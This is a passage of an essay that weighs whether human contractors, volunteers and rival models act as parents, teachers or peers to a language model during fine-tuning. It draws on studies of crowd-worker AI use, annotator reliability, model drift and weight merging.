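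The pattern of differences plausibly carries over too. If all of a company's contractors follow the same guidelines, its model should behave fairly uniformly, and a company with different guidelines should produce a noticeably different model.

Other features of teaching by non-parents fit demonstrations less well. When a hunter-gatherer child refuses to share, people in the camp respond to what the child has just done, for example with noises of disgust. A demonstration doesn't respond to anything the model did, so the nearest equivalent is a low rating during reinforcement learning. Contractors also mostly answer different prompts, so they teach the model the same general habits, such as politeness, without repeating the same lesson about any particular subject.

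The model's habits need not be slow to change, either. Concerted transmission produces uniformity because many people teach one learner, but how slowly the norms change depends on where the teachers got them. Among people, change is slow partly because those who apply the pressure acquired the same norms when they were young and cannot all drop them at once. A company can rewrite its guidelines in an afternoon and have several hundred contractors teach the opposite by the end of the week.

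Where contractors disagree, fine-tuning by itself does not favour the majority. Suppose that 70 percent of them answer a certain kind of question with a joke and 30 percent answer it plainly. If the model jokes with probability *q*, its average loss on the choice is

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* = 0.7. A model that fits the data perfectly therefore reproduces the split, as a newcomer would who copied one contractor at random. Conformist bias would require a value above 0.7. It can appear afterwards, however, if the company sets the finished product always to give the likeliest answer. The joke then appears every time, and users never see the habit of the other 30 percent.

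### Who gets to teach

People have to compete to become teachers, unlike parents, who become sources of culture by having children. Boyd and Richerson pointed out that this lets a trait spread simply because it helps people become teachers, even if it leaves them with fewer children. For example, if people who postpone having a family in order to study are more likely to get teaching posts, and their pupils pick up their ambition, that ambition can become more common even though these teachers raise fewer children.

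A small calculation shows how quickly this can work. Let *p* be the share of people with a trait, and suppose that it makes them *w* times as likely to become teachers. The share of teachers with the trait is then

*p*′ = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

If each pupil copies one teacher at random, *p*′ is also the trait's share in the next generation. With *w* = 2, a trait that starts at 10 percent rises to 18, 31, 47 and then 64 percent over four generations. This increase comes entirely from who is appointed to teach, so no pupil has to prefer the trait.

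OpenAI's screening test was a filter of this type. It favoured candidates who shared the researchers' judgements, so those judgements were probably more common among the contractors than among freelancers in general. The effect on the demonstrations may have been small, because much of the test concerned sensitive content, which appeared in only 0.9 percent of the fine-tuning prompts that OpenAI annotated for it. The unscreened group's similar preferences also suggest a small effect.

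Today's filters probably favour other traits. In a feature excerpted on Longreads, Dzieza writes that workers can earn decent money if they move fast, get lucky, have the right expertise and meet each platform's obscure productivity metrics. People who stay long enough to write many demonstrations are therefore likely to be quick and good at working out what a reviewer wants. Some of this probably shows in their answers, although no one seems to have measured it.

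Boyd and Richerson's process also requires pupils to grow up and compete for teaching posts. Otherwise, the trait goes through the filter only once. Models don't compete for contractors' jobs, so when human contractors write the demonstrations, *w* acts once in each round of hiring and the gains do not build up from one model to the next. They can build up when a company picks its best model to write the demonstrations for a successor, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron-4. The former pupil then becomes the teacher, and the traits that appealed to the people who chose it can spread again.

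### A pupil that cannot object

Human pupils have some say in what they learn. They can ask a teacher for reasons, decide that the teacher is foolish, or memorise an answer for an exam without believing it. They also choose whom to learn from when they can. Hewlett and colleagues note, for instance, that Chabu adolescents in Ethiopia told researchers they wanted to learn hunting from trusted older friends, good teachers or skilled hunters.

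Fine-tuning has little that corresponds to this. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) borrow a distinction from psychology between imitative learning, which is copying what others do, and instructed learning, which is being explicitly taught the knowledge or practice. They class supervised fine-tuning as imitative. A person can imitate an action without understanding its purpose, but understanding it helps a learner separate the steps that matter from the incidental ones.

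Liu and colleagues tried to add some of this understanding. They had a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, play both characters in everyday scenes set in different cultures, and generated a note on the intention behind each turn of the conversation. According to one note, a speaker was being humble because that is the Chinese custom towards someone older or of higher status. They then fine-tuned seven smaller models to continue the conversations and to write the notes, and compared the models' answers to World Values Survey questions with those of real respondents in five countries.

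On average across the countries, six of the seven models came closer to the real answers than they had with only a description of the respondent. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, with its distance from the survey falling from 0.60 to 0.51, where zero is a perfect match. Qwen2.5 7B got very slightly worse.

Liu and colleagues describe the notes as the instructed part of the training, but the model learns to reproduce a note as it would any other text. It may learn to produce an explanation of why a speaker was humble, and this may help it behave suitably in new situations. However, it has no opportunity during training to reject the explanation as wrong.

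A wary pupil gives less weight to a claim that conflicts with what they already know, but fine-tuning gives it more. The loss pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigned a low probability, so a wrong date with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while a correct date with a probability of 0.9 gets only 0.1. One mistake by a careless contractor can therefore affect the model more than one correct answer by a careful contractor.

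A model can still fail to adopt everything in its demonstrations. Many correct answers may outweigh a single mistake, or the company may stop training before the model learns an unusual habit. Both outcomes result from how often an example appears and how long training lasts. They can look like a pupil rejecting a lesson, but they involve no judgement of the person who wrote the example.

Contractors can still count as teachers, because the oblique route depends on who the teacher is in relation to the learner, and a novice in an initiation ceremony may have little more freedom to object than a model does. In fine-tuning, though, the pupil has no part in deciding which lessons are kept, because other people select them before the model is trained on them. OpenAI's contractors skipped prompts whose meaning was very unclear, and workers later in the process checked what Katya had written.

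## The case that demonstrations resemble peer transmission

A teacher usually belongs to an older generation than the pupil, but it is hard to say what would put a contractor in an older generation than a language model. The model's knowledge comes from text that people wrote, much of it recently and for the web. Someone who answered strangers' questions on a forum in 2024 may write demonstrations in 2026, and the same model may train on both. The model's users are also the contractor's contemporaries, and the contractor could easily be one of them. On the peer reading, a contractor is a member of a living population writing to a newcomer that learned nearly everything else it knows from the same population.

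The training method gives some support to the view that demonstrations resemble peer transmission. Pretraining and fine-tuning both make the next token in a text more probable, so a forum answer and a demonstration change the weights in the same way. If a company started paying a forum writer for the same kind of answers, it would be odd to reclassify that writer from the model's peer to its elder.

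The fact that contractors give instruction does little to weaken the comparison with peers, because peers also teach. In observations of 36 BaYaka children and adolescents in the Republic of Congo, Hewlett and colleagues found that about three quarters of the teaching in middle childhood, and 86 percent in adolescence, came from the learner's own generation.

One objection is that learning from today's adults doesn't make a model one of their generation, just as a child raised entirely by forty-year-olds picks up their culture without becoming forty. A defender can answer that a birth date places a child in a generation whatever the child learns, and that a model has nothing so definite. It is therefore reasonable to assign a model to a generation by the age of its culture, though the theory doesn't require this.

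### Thirteen thousand volunteers

The dataset that best fits the peer reading comes from OpenAssistant, a 2023 volunteer project whose models are long out of date. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced most of the dataset's 161,443 messages, which are in 35 languages. Some volunteers wrote what a user might ask, and others wrote the assistant's replies, which make up 69,614 of the messages.

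OpenAI had picked its forty contractors largely because they agreed with its researchers. OpenAssistant accepted any volunteer, without pay, and had the volunteers judge one another's work. They marked messages as spam or as breaches of the guidelines, scored them on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness, and ranked competing replies to the same message. Writers earned points on public leaderboards, and many of the points for a reply depended on how other volunteers later ranked it. A separate "Trollboard" listed the people with the most complaints against them, so that a small team of moderators knew whose work to check.

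A volunteer who wanted points therefore had a reason to find out what the others liked. If many did so, that was horizontal transmission in the ordinary sense, but it took place among the volunteers, and the model received the result. The volunteers were also alike, as groups of friends tend to be. Kilcher and colleagues report that their median age was 26 and that 89.1 percent identified as male, although only 270 people answered the survey.

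Ranking by peers can exaggerate a majority's taste. Suppose that 70 percent of volunteers prefer a joking reply to a plain one, and that every prompt has one reply of each kind. If a single volunteer chooses the better reply, the joke wins 70 percent of the time. If three volunteers vote, it wins with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

and with nine voters the figure is about 90 percent. Kilcher and colleagues combined several volunteers' rankings for each set of replies, and they trained one of their models only on the top-ranked conversations. Fine-tuning by itself would reproduce a 70–30 split, but a model trained on the winners of such votes learns from data in which the minority's taste has already shrunk.

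However, OpenAssistant's guidelines asked volunteers for replies that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and alert to safety, and Kilcher and colleagues found that the trained models followed these guidelines closely. On these points the volunteers, like OpenAI's contractors, were passing on standards that someone else had set, and they acted like peers only in what the guidelines left open.

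### Where the theory puts teachers

Under some definitions, demonstrations can count as peer transmission even without this evidence. In 2002, Hewlett and colleagues classed learning from any unrelated person as horizontal, including the influence of teachers, leaders, television and the internet.

Most other definitions are narrower. Acerbi and Parisi (2006), in *Cultural Transmission Between and Within Generations*, reserve "horizontal" for members of the same generation, as Hewlett himself did in the 2024 work with a different team. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* defines horizontal transmission as occurring within an age group and oblique transmission as running from older to younger people. In their 2023 experiment, Tamariz and colleagues counted experts as vertical sources, arguing that information flows mostly from experts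 to novices and that the reverse flow is seldom stronger.

| Usage | What separates the routes | Verdict on a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Hewlett and colleagues, 2002 | Whether the source is a parent | Horizontal |
| Acerbi and Parisi | Generation | Horizontal or oblique, depending on the model's generation |
| *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* | Age | Oblique, since every contractor is older than the model |
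| Tamariz and colleagues, 2023 | Expertise | Vertical for a hired lawyer, horizontal for an ordinary writer |

The 2002 usage gives the peer reading only trivial support, because it classes contractors as "horizontal" along with professors and newsreaders, meaning just that they are not parents. Defining peers by age is no better, since no human could then be a model's peer. The real disagreement is about whether a model belongs to the same generation as the people it learned from.

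Whether transmission is labelled oblique or horizontal may matter little for how fast culture changes. Hewlett and colleagues considered one-to-many transmission especially favourable to rapid change, and Tamariz and colleagues agreed in 2026 but called it oblique. Oblique and horizontal transmission also coincide in at least one mathematical model.

### What peers can teach, and what they get back

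Friends usually influence each other, and it would be strange if only one of them ever could. A contractor's answer changes the model, but the model in training doesn't affect the contractor, who may never see it. This difference counts against the comparison with peers, but it isn't decisive, because influence can also run backward in vertical and oblique transmission. Tamariz and colleagues mention daughters who persuade their parents to consider the environment when they shop.

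Peers also tend to be about equally experienced, and Acerbi and Parisi's simulations illustrate why that matters. Each of their 500 generations consisted of 100 small neural networks that had to move around a square, eating edible mushrooms and avoiding poisonous ones. Each network started with random weights and learned by imitation, adjusting its weights to bring its outputs closer to those of another network given the same inputs. This resembles fine-tuning on demonstrations but is simpler.

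The population gradually learned to feed itself when the young networks copied the five best performers of the previous generation, but never when they copied the five best of their own. Newborn networks had almost nothing worth copying, and whatever one generation discovered was not passed on to the next.

Contractors resemble the previous generation in that companies hire them because they can already do what the base model can't do reliably. The comparison is imperfect because a base model has already read a great deal, so its starting weights are far from random. Peers also helped in some of the simulations. The standard version added small random errors to the copying, which gave the population new behaviours to select from. Without those errors, the networks did better when they sometimes copied peers than when they copied only their elders, because peers supplied the variety that exact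 copying of elders had removed. Copying peers 60 percent of the time worked best.

### Crowd workers who ask a chatbot

Language models have some influence on the people who write for them. In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and checked its results against records of what the workers had typed and pasted. They estimated that workers had used a language model to help write 33 to 46 percent of the 46 summaries.

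*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) was a larger follow-up on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers. It estimated the share at around 30 percent when workers received no instructions about AI. Asking workers directly not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image they couldn't copy reduced the estimate from 27.6 to 15.9 percent.

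The newest measurement is far lower. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, so they did not have to guess from the wording. All the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 percent of the submissions. About 68 percent of the workers had used it for at least one submission, but 5 percent of all the workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

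Sehgal and colleagues point out that the two results are compatible, because summarising an abstract is a task people often give to a chatbot, while their own data covered more than 127,000 studies of every kind. Use also varies by platform. In surveys from the summer of 2025 with about 50 people in each group, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found signs of language-model use in under 10 percent of Prolific responses and over 80 percent of those from Mechanical Turk.

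For people who write demonstrations, 1 percent is probably too low. Sehgal and colleagues found help from ChatGPT more often in submissions that took longer and paid better, and writing an ideal answer for an AI company is long, comparatively well-paid work. They also could not detect the use of other chatbots, which three quarters of these workers used more than once a month. However, AI companies' suppliers police AI use more strictly than researchers do. Workers were paid for all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and in which Sehgal and colleagues confirmed that a ban on AI had been ignored. Mercor, by contrast, removes contractors it catches using AI, according to Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

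Cox's sources work on OpenAI's models, mostly rating and reviewing answers. One said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, which shows that the practice occurs in this workforce but not how common it is. Reviewers look for repetitive words, machine-like punctuation and work submitted suspiciously fast.

A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answer is carrying text from one model to another, and is hardly acting as a peer or a teacher. Chatbots may also influence the contractor's own habits, which is closer to what happens between friends, and there is some evidence of this. Xu and Malkin cite research finding that people had become more likely to use words that language models favour, such as "delve". Contractors also read a web that models increasingly help to write. For Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), researchers ran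 a detection program over about 490,000 English-language pages. ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* reports that, among the pages sampled in July 2026 that had appeared since ChatGPT's launch, 35 percent showed significant signs of AI writing.

An older model influences a contractor, who then influences a newer model. Models and people therefore influence each other as groups, even though the influence within any one pair of model and person goes only one way.

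If contractors use language models to write demonstrations, the demonstrations may also lose the variety that made peers useful in the mushroom simulations. In the Prolific follow-up, the summaries that the classifier attributed to language models scored 45.6 percent on a measure of similarity to one another, compared with 27.1 percent for those it attributed to people. They also kept more of the essential keywords, 40 percent compared with 31 percent. A company that checked only quality might well prefer them and not notice the loss of variety.

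### A rival's current model

Demonstrations from a rival company's current model resemble peer transmission more closely than demonstrations written by a contractor. The two models are the same kind of thing, trained at about the same time on overlapping text, and neither helped make the other. Influence can also go both ways, because the rival may train its next model on the learner's answers. Chatbots may affect how a contractor writes, but a contractor can't be retrained on the model's answers.

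Developers were already training models on other models' answers when OpenAssistant began, and its founders started the project partly because most open datasets consisted of such answers. GPT4All, for example, used answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and NVIDIA later used Mixtral's for Nemotron-4. The practice has grown since. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) connects the rising interest in AI-generated training data with the arrival of closed models such as GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, and *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) calls building data with language models a standard technique. *DataPrep-Bench* adds that when a model expands a small set of human examples into a large dataset, the result is based on the model's prior expectations rather than outside knowledge of the subject. A model trained on such data from a rival picks up much of the rival's outlook, and traits do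 spread between rival models.

Even here, the fit depends on the models' relative ability and on timing. A company usually copies a rival because the rival's model is better, so the exchange may be one-sided, and as Tamariz and colleagues used the term in 2023, a strong model teaching a raw one would count as vertical transmission. But a weak student who copies the best one in the class is still learning from a peer. Timing matters more, because datasets outlast the models that generated them. A model trained in 2026 on answers that GPT-4 gave in 2023 is learning from an unrelated elder, which is oblique transmission.

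## The case that the three modes do not fit a trained model

The parental, teaching and peer readings all apply Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's scheme loosely. The parental reading treats a company as the parent, the teaching reading accepts a pupil that cannot object, and the peer reading dates a model's generation by the age of the text it learned from. On the fourth reading, these difficulties all arise because the scheme describes a different kind of learner from a language model.

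### One learner instead of a population

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's equations track the share of a population that has a trait. A training run has only one learner, so there is no share to track. Deploying thousands of copies of the model doesn't create a population either, because the copies all have the same weights and don't normally learn from one another.

Researchers have raised the same problem in a related field, which studies neural networks that develop their own signals for communicating. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) argues that earlier work in that field did not fully capture cultural evolution, because cultural evolution requires a population of individuals who can try out, observe and reproduce behaviours.

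A single model does have something like the share of a population that has a trait. Asked the same question a hundred times, it may joke in 70 answers and reply plainly in 30. But this variation is within one learner, whereas in the theory 70 percent would mean that seven in ten people have the habit. A population changes as individual members learn or are replaced, while a little more training can change all hundred of the model's answers at once.

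### A loss with no term for the writer

"Parent", "teacher" and "peer" describe a learner's relation to someone else. The formula for the fine-tuning loss has no term for who wrote an answer, so the writer's relation to the model can matter only if it correlates with something else that affects training.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, show what a loss with a term for the writer could look like. Their method covers tasks with a fixed list of *K* possible answers, such as labelling a comment as toxic or harmless. It gives each annotator a reliability *β* between 0 and 1, and models the probability of that annotator's label as

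*βP* + (1 − *β*)/*K*

where *P* is the model's own probability for the label. Training estimates *β* for every annotator while it adjusts the weights. If every *β* equals 1, the ordinary loss returns.

Differentiating the logarithm of this expression shows how much an annotator's reputation affects the training step. The step is *βP* / (*βP* + (1 − *β*)/*K*) times its ordinary size. If there are four possible answers and the model gives the label a probability of 0.1, the step is 78 percent of its ordinary size for an annotator with a reliability of 0.9, and 4 percent for one with a reliability of 0.1.

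In tests by Ghiasvand and colleagues on three sets of real crowd labels, the method beat the best available alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. They had kept only the most and least reliable annotators, which made the contrast between annotators unusually sharp. Even the method's loss function represents only an annotator's reliability, not whether the annotator belongs to an earlier generation than the model or to the same one.

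Under the ordinary loss, a writer can still affect the trained model through the content, amount or order of the demonstrations, marks in the text, or shared starting weights. For example, a physician writes different answers from a poet, and 500 demonstrations usually change the weights more than five do.

The order of training data also leaves a trace in a model. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six successive batches of questions and answers about people identified by invented names. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could then tell names in the first batch from names in the last with over 90 percent accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six batches mixed together, its accuracy was still about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If one group of contractors wrote the first batch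 and another the last, the model could retain some trace of which group it learned from, but only as a difference in when it saw their examples.

Labels in the text can identify its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it during most of pretraining. Their model matched an ordinary one while using a third less data. It also scored 7.3 percentage points higher on a test of common sense when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site than with that of the forum 4chan. From tests with scrambled addresses, Gao and colleagues concluded that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. A company could similarly put a contractor's number in front of each demonstration, and the model might learn that contractor's habits without any information about who the contractor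 was.

Without marks that identify a text's source, models must tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with such marks were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt.

In subliminal learning, a model passes a preference to a copy of itself through lists of numbers. Shared starting weights matter for this effect, and a human contractor who writes demonstrations has no starting weights in common with the model.

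The argument from the loss shows that the route has no effect of its own, but the route may still be informative because it may reliably correlate with a difference that does have an effect. For example, an earlier model from the same company may share weights with its successor, and contractors usually contribute late in training.

### A learner that can start again

A company can save a model's weights, fine-tune the model on one set of demonstrations, then return to the saved weights and use a different set. A child cannot return to the age of six and learn from another teacher. A trait lasts in a human population only if new people learn it, because those who have it die, whereas saved weights last as long as somebody stores them. A company can also remove a trait without teaching a replacement, by going back to a version from before the model learned it.

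The choice of starting weights can have large effects. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained chains of a small language model, OPT-125m, on an invented world of 2,000 people, each living in some city. In one set of chains, 30 percent of each generation's training text stated the current facts, and the previous model wrote the rest. Half of these chains restarted from the original pretrained weights in every generation, while the others continued from the previous generation's weights.

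| Chance that a person moves between generations | Starting weights | Names the current city | Names an outdated city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Original pretrained | 19% | 0% |
| 0% | Previous generation's | 65% | 0% |
| 40% | Original pretrained | 12% | 8% |
| 40% | Previous generation's | 28% | 21% |

Someone who knew only who wrote the training text could not have told the two kinds of chain apart. Carrying on was not always better. When Le used abstracts of research papers, the chains that carried on became steadily worse at predicting rare words, while those that restarted levelled off.

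A model trained from an earlier model's weights inherits what that model acquired in training. Biologists call such inheritance Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire in life. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculated how much it speeds up adaptation. In their model, the best behaviour suddenly changes, and one individual in 10,000 already follows the new one. Under Darwinian evolution, each family line keeps its behaviour, so the population adapts only as the rare line outgrows the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted line also learns, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the result.

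In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the Darwinian process took about 145 generations to reduce the lost growth to 1 percent of its initial level, and the Lamarckian process took 22. A third process, in which each generation also tried a random improvement before learning, took 6.2. They call it agent-directed evolution because the agent can choose how many variants to try. As the well-adapted line becomes rarer, the time the Darwinian process takes grows without limit, but the expected time for the other two stays bounded.

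These results come from theory and simulation, and they assume that learning moves towards the right behaviour. If the target is wrong, the lineage that learns approaches the wrong behaviour just as quickly. The contrast with people is also weaker than the biological terms suggest. In Boyd and Richerson's guided variation, people improve what they have learned and pass on the improved version. Copying a weight file differs because the successor does not have to be taught, and it receives even the habits that nobody thought of teaching.

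### Drift, immigration and recombination

Gilestro offers the fullest alternative to the three routes. He borrows from population genetics, the study of how gene variants become common or disappear, and treats a model's knowledge as a collection of facts, skills and ways of behaving, each with a frequency.

In the simplest case, a parent model generates *n* samples and a child model adopts the frequencies it finds in them. If *n* is 200, an item with a frequency of one in a thousand has about an 82 percent chance of being absent, in which case the child cannot pass it on. Geneticists call this kind of accidental loss "drift", and Gilestro's copying process is identical to their standard model of drift. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved the same equivalence for the simplest models of text, which choose each word independently. The population here is the set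 of training samples, so drift can occur with only one learner at a time.

Fresh data from the real world act like immigrants, because they can bring back items that the line has lost. Suppose that each generation adds *m* real samples to the *n* inherited ones, and define diversity as the chance that two random draws differ. When *m* is much smaller than *n*, two draws from the new training set come from the same inherited sample with probability of about 1/*n*. They then match, which reduces diversity. With probability of about 2*m*/*n*, one of the two is a real sample, and on average such pairs differ as often as two draws from the real source. Renewal is therefore 2*m* times as likely as loss, and diversity settles at

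*H* = *H*\* × 2*m* / (2*m* + 1)

where *H*\* is the diversity of the source. The size of the inherited sample appears in both probabilities and cancels out. With a single real sample in each generation, the line settles at two thirds of the source's diversity. With ten, it settles at 95 percent, and it makes no difference whether the child inherits hundreds of samples or millions. The number of real samples matters, and their share of the training set does not.

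This result holds only if the real samples are a small minority, arrive in every generation, and come from a source that never changes. The child must also copy frequencies exactly, and the line must have had time to settle.

The formula also describes overall diversity, which can be high even when most rare items are gone. An item of frequency *p* appears among *m* real samples with probability 1 − e^(−*mp*). Ten samples would include a one-in-ten-thousand item about once in a thousand generations, and 10,000 samples would include it only 63 percent of the time. Le's experiments with simple word-counting models show this loss of rare items. With 3,000 fresh words among the 30,000 in each generation, the formula implies almost no loss of diversity, but after twelve generations a line trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* had only about half of its original coverage of rare words.

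Le's calculation of drift, which had no adjustable numbers, predicted the rare-word coverage of every such line to within three percentage points. It was less accurate for OPT-125m. Each generation of that model restarted from the pretrained weights and trained only on its predecessors' output. After ten generations, the model still had 59 percent of its rare words, while the calculation had predicted 33 percent. The pretrained weights probably kept supplying words that the training text had lost.

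Gilestro's own trained networks also departed from the exact model, as he reports:

| Process | Exact model | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Matches the standard genetic model | Small sequence generators lost variety more slowly than predicted, an image generator faster |
| Fresh real data | Ten samples per generation keep 95% of diversity | Fresh data always reduced the loss; the image generator needed about 10% real data, where the exact model needed 5% |
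| Averaging several parents | Extra parents do not make a rare item likelier to survive | On hard tasks, averaging language models' weights scored 0.41, no better than the best parent |
| Recombination | A child can combine skills that no single parent had | On easier tasks, merged language models scored 0.87 and their best parent 0.81 |

The 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) rule comes from the exact model. Results from the trained networks move in the direction it predicts, but those networks were small generators rather than language models, so the 95 percent figure can't be applied directly to training an assistant.

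Gilestro treats human contractors as a source of immigrants rather than as parents, teachers or peers. People supplied only about 1 percent of the demonstrations for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, but that was about 10,000 items, and in the theory the number of immigrants matters rather than their share. The comparison is loose, because a company can change its contractors' guidelines at any time, whereas the theory assumes a fixed source.

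Averaging parents corresponds to blending inheritance, an idea that predates the discovery of genes. In 1867, Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that if offspring were averages of their parents, a rare advantage would be halved at every cross and soon vanish. Gilestro finds the same dilution when a child model learns from the average of several parents' outputs. If one parent in ten produces an item 1 percent of the time, the average produces it 0.1 percent of the time. A child that copied one parent at random would have a one-in-ten chance of inheriting the full 1 percent. The two methods perform equally well for rare items, so additional parents bring no benefit there, but common items survive better under averaging.

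Merging combines the weights of trained models without retraining a child on their outputs. Gilestro likens it to recombination in sexual reproduction, which can bring together useful variants from different parents. But averaging weights dilutes each parent's contribution. On the hard tasks, averaging scored 0.41, while keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 0.50.

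Merging worked badly when the parent models had learned contradictory conventions. Gilestro taught pairs of language models to sort lists in opposite directions when the question did not specify a direction. At full conflict, the merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on these questions, compared with 0.23 to 0.25 for their parents. Parents that had trained for longer on unrelated tasks merged without harm.

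### When contractors disagree

Training on a dataset written by many contractors resembles averaging several parents, because the model learns from all of their answers at once. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if all contributors are equally likely to answer each prompt, the model that minimises the loss reproduces the average of their answer distributions. The earlier 70–30 split between jokes and plain answers is one case of this result. If contractors split between "yes" and "no", the model learns to give each answer some of the time, and the split gives it no particular reason to compromise with "maybe".

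A model that averages many people's demonstrations can outperform every one of those people if it always gives its most likely answer, which amounts to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when it chose its most likely moves. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 didn't outperform those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. Voting cancels mistakes only when people make different ones, so it won't remove a mistake that contractors all make because they follow the same mistaken guideline.

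Contractors don't usually answer every kind of prompt equally often, and this gives the model a way to learn when each answer applies. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, write the distribution that the model learns as

*f*(answer | prompt) = Σ *g*(*i* | prompt) × *f*ᵢ(answer | prompt)

where *f*ᵢ describes how contributor *i* answers, and *g* is the probability that contributor *i* is the one who wrote the answer, given the prompt. Suppose that an American contractor always uses miles and a French one always uses kilometres. If they share all prompts equally, the model uses each unit half the time. If the American writes 90 percent of the answers about Texas, the model uses miles in 90 percent of its answers about Texas. The writer's identity has returned to the mathematics, but only as a pattern in who answers what.

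Abreu and colleagues tested both possibilities by fine-tuning GPT-2 on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about an invented world. When 100 experts each knew a random 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model's most likely answer was correct for over 80 percent of questions. When the experts knew about different subjects, the model could also outperform every expert, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. The project Katya joined may have met part of the second condition, since its contractors wrote their own prompts and probably chose subjects they were comfortable with.

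Real fine-tuning is less tidy than these results imply. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that contradictory answers to nearly identical prompts interfere with learning. Putting the conflicting examples in separate batches raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 82.3 to 85.1 percent and worked better than deleting them.

A model may also apply a habit well beyond the prompts where it learned it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small models under 15 opening instructions to teach them habits such as mentioning goblins. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other instructions, while habits learned under some more unusual instructions stayed confined to those instructions. The more the model's internal state under an instruction differed from its default state, the less habits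 learned under it tended to spread, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models.

When contractors disagree, what the model learns depends largely on the prompts. It mixes their answers if nothing in the prompts distinguishes one contractor's cases from another's. If the prompts do differ, the model can learn which answers go with which prompts, but a contractor's habit may still appear in ordinary conversations if the prompts distinguish the cases only weakly.

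### Naming the population

A training run has only one learner, but this is not a strong objection to using Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's scheme, because the scheme applies to a child only as a member of a group. A model can also belong to a group, such as a company's successive releases or all the models in use at one time. The scheme then needs only a rule for deciding which models are parents and which belong to the same generation.

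Some researchers have applied the labels to models in this way. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* describes earlier experiments, in which each network taught the next, as vertical transmission. Each generation in those experiments had only one member, so there were no peers or unrelated elders to learn from, and "vertical" means little more than "from the previous model". Gilestro also uses the term broadly, applying it to information passed from one generation of models to the next even when a new model comes from merging existing peers.

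*When to retire* (2026), a study of how teaching evolves, uses the stricter three-way division, in which only unrelated members of the parental generation count as oblique sources. The table applies that division to three possible populations.

| Population | Vertical | Oblique | Horizontal | A contractor's demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's successive releases | A release trains its successor | None, if each generation has one model | None, if each generation has one model | Comes from outside |
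| All companies' models, grouped by release date | A company's earlier model trains its successor | Another company's earlier model | Another company's current model | Comes from outside |
| People, with models as a channel between them | A parent's words reach their own child through a model | An older stranger's words reach a younger user | A contemporary's words reach a user | Oblique or horizontal, depending on the user's age |

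In the last row, a model is much like a book, in that one person learns from another through it. Le analyses such a population, where some people find facts out for themselves at a cost *c* and others ask a model at almost no cost. The next model trains on what both groups write. As more people rely on asking, the model becomes less accurate, until asking is no better overall than finding out. Its accuracy is then 1 − *c*, or 70 percent if finding out costs 0.3 of the value of a correct answer. Le derived this mathematically and checked it by simulation, but did not test it on real users.

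Choosing a population gives all three labels a meaning again, but it doesn't make a contractor the model's parent, teacher or peer. In the first two populations, transmission runs between models, and the contractor belongs to neither generation. In the third, the contractor is a member, but the learner is the person who reads the model's answers.

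## Does the route set the speed of change in theory?

The prediction that traits spread faster through peers than through parents has less support in the theory's own equations than its usual wording suggests. In the simplest equations, a trait spreads at exactly the same speed by either route. It spreads faster through peers only when each learner meets several of them, or meets them repeatedly, and is disposed to pick up the new trait.

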